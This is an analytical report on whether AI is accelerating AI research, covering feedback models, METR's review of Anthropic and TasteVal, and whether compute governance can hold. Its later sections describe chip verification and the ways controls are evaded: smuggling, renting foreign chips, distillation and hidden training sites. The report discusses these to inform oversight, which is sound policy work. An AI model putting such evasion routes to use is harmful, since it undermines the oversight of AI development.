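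If 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, that would count against the AI Futures Project's forecast but wouldn't refute it. Suppose an observer thinks the project and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and that the project gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 while the sceptic gives it 5%. Her confidence in the project would fall from 50% to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%, if the milestone didn't arrive, and rise to 92% if it did. If she instead compared Christiano's one-in-three forecast of superintelligence with a sceptic's 1%, starting again from even odds, a year without superintelligence would lower her confidence in Christiano only to about 40%.

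In *AI #194*, Zvi expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that worrying about AI was foolish. He thinks forecasters should then lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost for giving Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 if Hillary Clinton had won. The year won't be a fair test of the AI Futures Project's forecast or Christiano's if companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, because both forecasts assume they won't.

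## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasters moved their dates sharply in November 2026 because METR had found that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This speedup affects every strategy, since governments don't speed up with the technology. If AI improves twice as fast as before, an inspectorate that takes 18 months to set up will open after three years' worth of progress at the old pace. A country three months behind the leader will have six months' worth of that progress to make up.

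Planners could adjust to a pace that doubled once and stayed there. It would be much harder to plan for a pace that kept rising because each new model sped up work on the next.

### The feedback model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. On one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is a doubling roughly every nine months. In a common version of the model,

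growth rate of A = k × L^λ ÷ A^β

where L is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become so much harder to find that steady progress has required ever more research.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. L is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

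In an invented example, λ is 0.8, so doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 74%. If β is 0.6, the growing scarcity of ideas divides the rate by 1.52, so overall growth speeds up by 15% with each doubling of A. If β is 1, scarcity halves the rate, so overall growth slows by 13% with each doubling.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
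| **β = 0.6** | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| **β = 1** | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 20 years |

AI does all the research in both rows, but progress still slows down in the lower one. This contrasts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. The acceleration in the upper row can't continue forever, because the time each doubling takes would shrink to zero within eight years. The exponents would have to change before then, for instance as software approached the limits of its hardware.

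*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to express a similar condition. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they fade. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up. It could also make rapid progress while still below 1, for example by buying more chips.

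### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to the simple model is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips, and adding a million AI researchers wouldn't increase the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Economists account for this by making research effort depend on both researchers' work and computing power. If the two matter equally, effort is the square root of their product, so doubling the work on the same chips raises effort by only 41%. In the example, keeping the stock of chips fixed cuts the effective λ from 0.8 to 0.4. With β still at 0.6, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(−0.2), so progress slows instead of accelerating. The doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months instead of 12, 10.4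 and 9.1.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it can't, extra AI researchers soon add nothing, whereas the number of chips hardly matters if it easily can. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how well it can from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

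Companies also keep buying chips, and the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI earns them money to buy more, which is another feedback loop, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

Work that only people can do and uneven progress within the software limit the loop in much the same way. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, and further improvements to it could never bring the total below 50. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could help with the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures.

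### From more code to faster progress

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the figures vary widely depending on what they measure.

| What changed at Anthropic | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Company's report |
| Productivity of staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Staff's own estimates |
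| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's analysis |

Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, the increase in code still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Doubling researchers' output also needn't double the rate of progress, and in the invented example with a fixed stock of chips, it would speed up progress by only 32%.

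The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic hadn't explained what it asked or how long people spent answering.

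Controlled trials would be better evidence, but many programmers no longer want to work without AI. In METR's (2026) survey of developers in its own study, 30–50% said they were leaving some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on these tasks, so the study likely underestimates the speed-up.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more systematic measure. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the company used Slack messages and other work records to grade its research and development from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than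 90% of the work, and none reached AL5. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and the rest went on as before, the company's work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If it took over 90%, the speed-up would be tenfold. The real gain could be larger than 1.35 times, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, since supervising it takes time.

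Faster research could also help safety, if companies apply it to safety work. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, compared with about 12% for research driven by AI.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, headcount and software efficiency, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

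The 1.9-fold figure uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought AI probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The website Globaia gives METR's guess for AI's share as about 80%, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. Most of this speedup came from AI helping people, and AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

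A new technique can also cause a burst of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025, though a more recent technique might.

The result also depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The three more models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 make that argument much harder to defend. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

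Counting unreleased models could exaggerate the speed-up if METR dated older models by their release. Suppose the newest model would normally come out three months after its training ended. Counting it three months early would put 15 months of progress into a 12-month period, which would look like a speed-up of 1.25 times. That effect is too small to explain the whole result. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate, so Anthropic may have sped up more than the industry has.

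The bigger problem for outsiders is that much of the evidence is missing. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose only what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster and so increase the risks. This is a good reason to keep research methods secret. But outsiders can't check METR's report that it saw no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over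 the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident in this assessment either, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

### Choosing experiments

Computing power limits research less if AI can choose better experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts on TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn designed to measure this skill separately from programming. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the model was compared with the best human attempt at each task.

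A model that reaches the expert's score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

But their final scores, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both results can be true if scores rise very slowly late in a run, because a slightly better researcher can then reach the same score many hours earlier without finishing far ahead.

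The tasks are also easier to learn from than most real research, because each gives a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

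Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the result may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

TasteVal doesn't test whether AI can choose which problems to work on. Models have done worse at judging safety proposals, and they show the same weakness in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions. Anthropic tested Claude on smaller decisions, checking whether it could choose a better next step than a human at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

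### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reported gains, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising. At 9%, productivity doubles about every eight points, or every seven months at the index's earlier pace of 14 points a year. To reach the threshold, it would need to double about every five points, or every four months at the same pace.

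This estimate predates METR's findings and leaves out AI's ability to choose experiments. On TasteVal, the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point is like having about 15% more computing power for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI ran a whole laboratory, this rate of improvement would make the loop self-sustaining under most of Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of the return to better researchers.

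In that calculation, if a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the higher estimates, and under none of them if experiments also took more than about 30%. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on short, single-chip tasks carries over to the largest laboratories.

METR's finding that the pace doubled doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold and become self-sustaining. That depends on what would happen if the company stopped adding staff and chips, and METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, not growth itself. Most likely, AI now speeds up research substantially but still needs growing inputs to keep progress accelerating. The margin is small enough that this could change within a year or two.

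### Data that would show a change

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They think companies could share these figures without revealing their methods. They found no data on how much computing power AI companies use to run such systems.

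The lack of data makes estimates of λ/β very uncertain. If progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates of efficiency growth across the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, roughly in line with past growth in staff numbers and chips, the ratio is ln 3.5 ÷ ln 3 = 1.1 on the low estimate and ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 on the high one. With a fixed stock of chips and the equal weights used earlier, the ratio is halved. The loop would then slow down on the low estimate (0.6) and barely accelerate on the high one (1.05).

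The clearest sign of a strengthening feedback loop would be software efficiency growing faster each year at a company that had stopped adding staff and computing power. Weaker signs would be the productivity gain from each point of capability rising from 9% towards 15%, or AI starting to lead work whose results take a lot of resources to check, such as designing new architectures.

If the loop of AI speeding up AI research were stalling, it might still look impressive from outside for some time. Agents would write more code and lead a larger share of the work, but software efficiency would grow no faster because the agents would be waiting for chips or for people to decide what to try next.

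## Whether controlling computing power still works

If AI agents have to wait for chips to do research, a government that controls the chips has some control over the pace of AI. Export controls, the Off Switch and Plan A all rely on this. How long that control lasts depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips, and on how easily they can get round the restrictions.

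### Why strategists chose chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI by controlling computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, two of the other main inputs to AI, at almost no cost, and a government can't recall them once they are public. The American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

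Chips are easier to control for several reasons. Large numbers of them are hard to hide, because a frontier training run needs a big data centre with heavy cooling and a great deal of power. In 2023, only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few companies make them. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

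Sastry and colleagues also argued that rules about how people use AI wouldn't be enough. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so if someone steals the model or a developer publishes it, nobody can find all the copies. Training is much easier to notice. But they acknowledged that better algorithms could weaken controls on computing power, that small specialised models could be dangerous, and that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. The 19 co-authors disagreed about which of the paper's example policies, if any, were desirable.

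### Seeing, withholding and enforcing

The least intrusive way to use control over computing power is to find out who could be training large AI models. Governments could require cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs, or keep an international register of who owns each advanced chip. Suppose an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in training. A company with 30,000 of them could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, and a company with 3,000 would need more than two and a half years. Officials with a good register would therefore know which companies to watch, but not what those companies were doing with their chips. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

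Governments can also restrict who gets chips. A country can do this without its rival's consent as long as it and its allies control the supply, which is why export controls came first. They could use the same control to reserve chips for beneficial projects or slow down AI everywhere.

The most ambitious use of controls on computing power is to enforce an agreed limit. Manufacturers could design chips that won't run a very large job until several parties approve it, or slow the connections between chips so that only a limited number can work together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the FLOP used in each training run. The coalition would also track chips and check how their owners use them,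 since neither country would accept the limits on trust.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check that the owners of known data centres are telling the truth about what they run, and that nobody is using other chips in secret. Six methods could help.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
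|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps records of what it runs, for confidential analysis | Some versions common, but not secure against a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work and check that the totals add up | Needs development |
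| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Mostly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | In use for other purposes |

Suppose a company with 10,000 chips declares work that should keep 7,000 of them busy, but inspectors estimate from its power meters that 9,000 are running. The inspectors would then know to ask what the extra 2,000 are doing.

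Network taps could reveal more without exposing trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting them on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors at first receive only the hashes. Later they pick some, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If a forbidden project left traces in 1,000 records and inspectors checked a random 1% of all records, they would have about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000) of missing every trace. If it left traces in only 100 records, that chance would be 37%.

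*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the cost of these outer taps at less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building is harder.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Nvidia also has software that can show which country a chip is in. But customers don't have to use it, and the company has opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

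Methods for proving what the chips compute are much less advanced. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is still urging the American government to get one fully verifiable data centre built. Baker and colleagues expected that a cheating state could defeat the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that, even on pessimistic assumptions, verifying AI work in data centres looked possible within a few years with a serious effort.

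Plan A combines most of these methods. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would send inspectors to the few factories that make AI chips, and would trace existing chips through the manufacturers' customer records. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, and each country's auditors could inspect the other's centres. The monitoring devices would take one to two years to prepare. The two countries would use cruder kill switches until the chips' remote shut-off was ready.

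Critics have said these rules would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that they resemble American controls on addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but leave most people alone. It guesses that chips would cost a few percent more, and concedes that a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom. The reply is convincing about AI chips, since few companies buy them in bulk. If ordinary computers became numerous enough to train frontier models, Plan A would also require taxing or redesigning them, which would affect many more people.

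Plan A calculates that a secret project using the roughly 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That calculation depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

### What better algorithms do to a limit

If training efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take a third as much after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two. A government that had set a limit of 10^26 FLOP to prevent such models would have to keep lowering the limit. Laws that use compute thresholds have the same problem.

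Estimates of the real rate differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 700-fold rise in software efficiency between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The last column of the table below shows how many H100s could train the same model in 100 days, compared with about 29,000 today.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after 2 years | FLOP needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 5 years |
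|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 300 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 3.5-fold | 8.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 55 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1 |

Five years of tenfold gains seem implausible, but even at the slowest rate, a few racks would be enough to do the work of a huge data centre.

Limits on the number of chips weaken in the same way. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Those 750 chips would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations. If efficiency triples each year, they could train an equally capable model in 14 months by late 2028, and in under five months by late 2029.

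How much this matters depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to prevent anyone from building a model that could help make a biological weapon, the dangerous level of capability stays fixed while the cost of reaching it keeps falling, so controls can only delay the danger. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, better algorithms weaken the controls less, because the leader can use them too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, so the leaders are advancing too.

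The lead can be expressed as a length of time. Suppose a rival has 1/R as much computing power as the leader but equally good algorithms, and its effective computing power (chips multiplied by efficiency) grows g-fold a year. It will reach the leader's present position in

ln R ÷ ln g years.

A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power and a fixed stock of chips is 2.1 years behind if its efficiency triples each year. If its stock of chips also triples each year, the combined yearly growth factor, g, is 9 and the delay is about one year.

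Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This addresses the right problem, but it requires controlling ideas, which is hard enough that strategists turned to chips instead. A limit on training would help somewhat, since researchers need chips to test new methods.

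### Running, spreading and copying models

Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this, but control of the chips still does, because running a model for longer, or running more copies, takes more chips. However, a few chips can do a lot with a stolen model. Suppose a hidden site has 1,000 chips, each able to run ten copies of a stolen model that does research as well as a human expert. The site could never have trained the model, but it now has the equivalent of 10,000 human experts working around the clock. Chip controls are therefore much weaker without good security at the AI companies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of running AI also falls about 40-fold a year, faster than any of the estimates for training. Barnett and Scher's open questions include the consequences of this shift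 towards computing at run time and whether compute governance is viable.

Spreading a training run over many small sites has so far been less of a threat. The chips have to exchange data constantly, and slow connections between sites leave much of their computing power unused. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If efficiency triples each year, a run at 0.1% of today's frontier scale could match today's best models in a little over six years. Rules can also count connected sites together. The American rule on rented chips does this, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

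Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a more immediate problem. The weaker model gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without the chips that training required. Customs officers can't stop this, because only text crosses the border.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. As mentioned earlier, an American official gives distillation more credit for narrowing the gap than people familiar with Chinese developers do.

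The best Chinese models were about four months behind in mid-2026 on Epoch's index. As a rough estimate from the formula above, a rival with about half the leader's computing power would be four months behind if effective computing power grows ninefold a year (9^(1/3) = 2.1). If Chinese developers have much less than half, something besides chips must be making up the difference. It could be distillation, better engineering, or benchmarks that overstate how good their models are. The American official had a reason to prefer distillation as the explanation, since it suggests that China's progress depends on American work.

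Distillation lets a developer copy only models it can use, so it is unlikely to overtake the best models by this method alone. American companies could widen their lead by closing suspicious accounts or keeping their strongest models private, although both measures would also hurt honest customers.

### Four years of export controls

The United States has changed its rules on chips for China repeatedly, as Reuters and AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) recount.

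| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Adds weaker chips, and overseas companies with headquarters in China |
| January–May 2025 | Announces worldwide licensing, then drops it days before it takes effect |
| April–July 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, then agrees to grant them |
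| December 2025 | Agrees to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips in other countries to Chinese companies |

The H200 chips that Nvidia may now sell to China are roughly 18 months behind its best. The American government takes 25% of the sales revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). From December 2025 to May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Figures in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investors' report, suggest that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all the approved chips were H200s and reached their buyers, they would supply more than half of that. Many may not have arrived, because Beijing was telling companies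 to buy H200s only in special circumstances. Still, with sales approved on this scale, China's progress is no longer much of a test of whether chip controls can hold it back.

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. At $40,000 each, that amount would buy at most about 60,000 H100 chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China, but he told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. Plan A's inspectors would have to find smuggled chips.

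Chinese companies also got round the rules by renting chips in countries such as Malaysia, which they thought was legal. These rented chips supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The rule of November 2026 gives data centres that already rent to Chinese companies until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. American officials now say that such renting has been illegal since 2023, which will probably surprise many of the companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

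*Chip-Exportkontrollen* gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the rule's effect. China was on course to add the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of them rented abroad, bringing its total to 3 million. If the rule prevented half of that new renting, the total would be 2.7 million. If it stopped all renting, old and new, the total would be about 1.9 million. With efficiency tripling each year, the first outcome would set Chinese AI back by less than a month by the end of 2027, and the second by about three months. A developer that relied mostly on rented chips would be set back much more than this national average.

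The same German report says that several Chinese developers are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. If so, these averages understate the shortage. But the rule was only about two weeks old then, so earlier shortages probably caused much of the delay.

Chinese companies rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, which is good evidence that the controls restrict them. They would have little reason to do either if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. Huang, who profits from selling to China, argues that the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. He may be right. Huawei now expects to finish its next AI chip three quarters earlier than planned. But Beijing discourages purchases of American chips even when Washington allows them, so it would probably support its own industry without the controls. Controls on chipmaking equipment,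 which the Institute for Progress wants to strengthen, are likely to matter more in the long run than controls on chips.

### Which forecasts make the cost worthwhile

A limit on training is useful from the time dangerous models become possible until someone can train one on a cluster small enough to hide. Suppose the first dangerous model takes 1,000 times as much computing power as inspectors might overlook. This period would last 6.3 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3) if efficiency tripled each year, and three years if it grew tenfold each year. If automating AI research doubled the pace of progress in algorithms, the 6.3 years would shrink to about three.

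Suppose also that chip registers, inspections and limits cost $5 billion a year from now on. The table divides the total cost by the number of years the limits do any good, using periods of six and three years.

| | Danger begins in 3 years | Danger begins in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency triples each year** | $7.5 billion | $22 billion |
| **Efficiency grows tenfold each year** | $10 billion | $38 billion |

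In this example, when dangerous AI arrives matters more than how fast efficiency improves. Someone who expects it around 2029 has a good case for paying for controls now, while someone who agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert expects AGI in 2050, should mostly wait. Even then, it would be sensible to keep records of chip sales and develop the monitoring devices, because both are cheap and neither can be done quickly in an emergency.

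If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, devices that take one to two years to develop will probably be late. Governments would then have to rely on cruder methods: counting chips, questioning staff, spying, and cutting the power to data centres. If a new kind of AI needs little computing power from the start, chip controls probably would not help at all.

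### Evidence that would settle the matter

The erosion rate is the easiest part to test. A research group could train a model from scratch to match the best one of two years earlier, without using any stronger model's answers, and publish how much computing power it needed. Needing a ninth of what the earlier model used would confirm that efficiency triples each year, while needing only a hundredth would mean that limits on training can gain very little time. Repeating the test with a stronger model's answers allowed would show how much computing power this copying, called distillation, saves.

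To test verification, the American government could build the data centre that the Institute for Progress proposes and pay several teams to try to hide a forbidden training run in it. If skilled teams kept failing, Plan A would look much more practical. The search for hidden sites needs a separate test, because even perfect monitoring of known data centres wouldn't find chips that never reached them.

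The February deadline for data centres will be a partial test of export controls. If the rule stops nearly all renting and the estimate above is right, the best Chinese models should be about seven months behind instead of four by the end of 2027. Other changes could hide the effect, including sales of H200s, new Huawei chips and American efforts against distillation. If the rule stops only half of the new renting, the expected added delay is less than a month, too small to detect on a benchmark.

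## What frontier regulation needs from forecasts and strategy

The main frontier laws use training compute to determine which developers must do extra safety work. They don't limit anyone's chips or restrict what those developers can train. Each law still depends on forecasts. Legislators who choose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP are predicting that models above it will be more dangerous than models below it, that this will still be true when the law takes effect, and that officials will be able to supervise everyone who crosses it.

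A government that decides not to regulate is also relying on a forecast that any harm will be visible and small enough to repair before rules are needed. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) accept that most early rules will have to rely on projections, but they think it would be a mistake to wait for many of the risks to appear, because safeguards take time to develop.

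### Who has to do what

| | Trigger | Main duties | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | More than 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission |
| **California's SB 53** | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
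| **New York's RAISE Act** | Same as California's | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents, and registration | Legislature |
| **Company safety frameworks** | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Safeguards the company has promised | The company |

The European threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act. These provisions let officials correct mistakes in both directions, but only if officials notice the mistakes. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the act gave the Commission powers to enforce them from August 2026.

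California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Its computing-power threshold includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. All developers above the threshold must publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

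The revenue test is based on the assumption that the greatest dangers will come from companies that already earn a lot. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers would escape the fuller duties. Anthropic proposed a federal rule in June 2026 that would close this gap, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rule would cover developers above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

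California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both criteria favour compute thresholds over tests of what a finished model can do.

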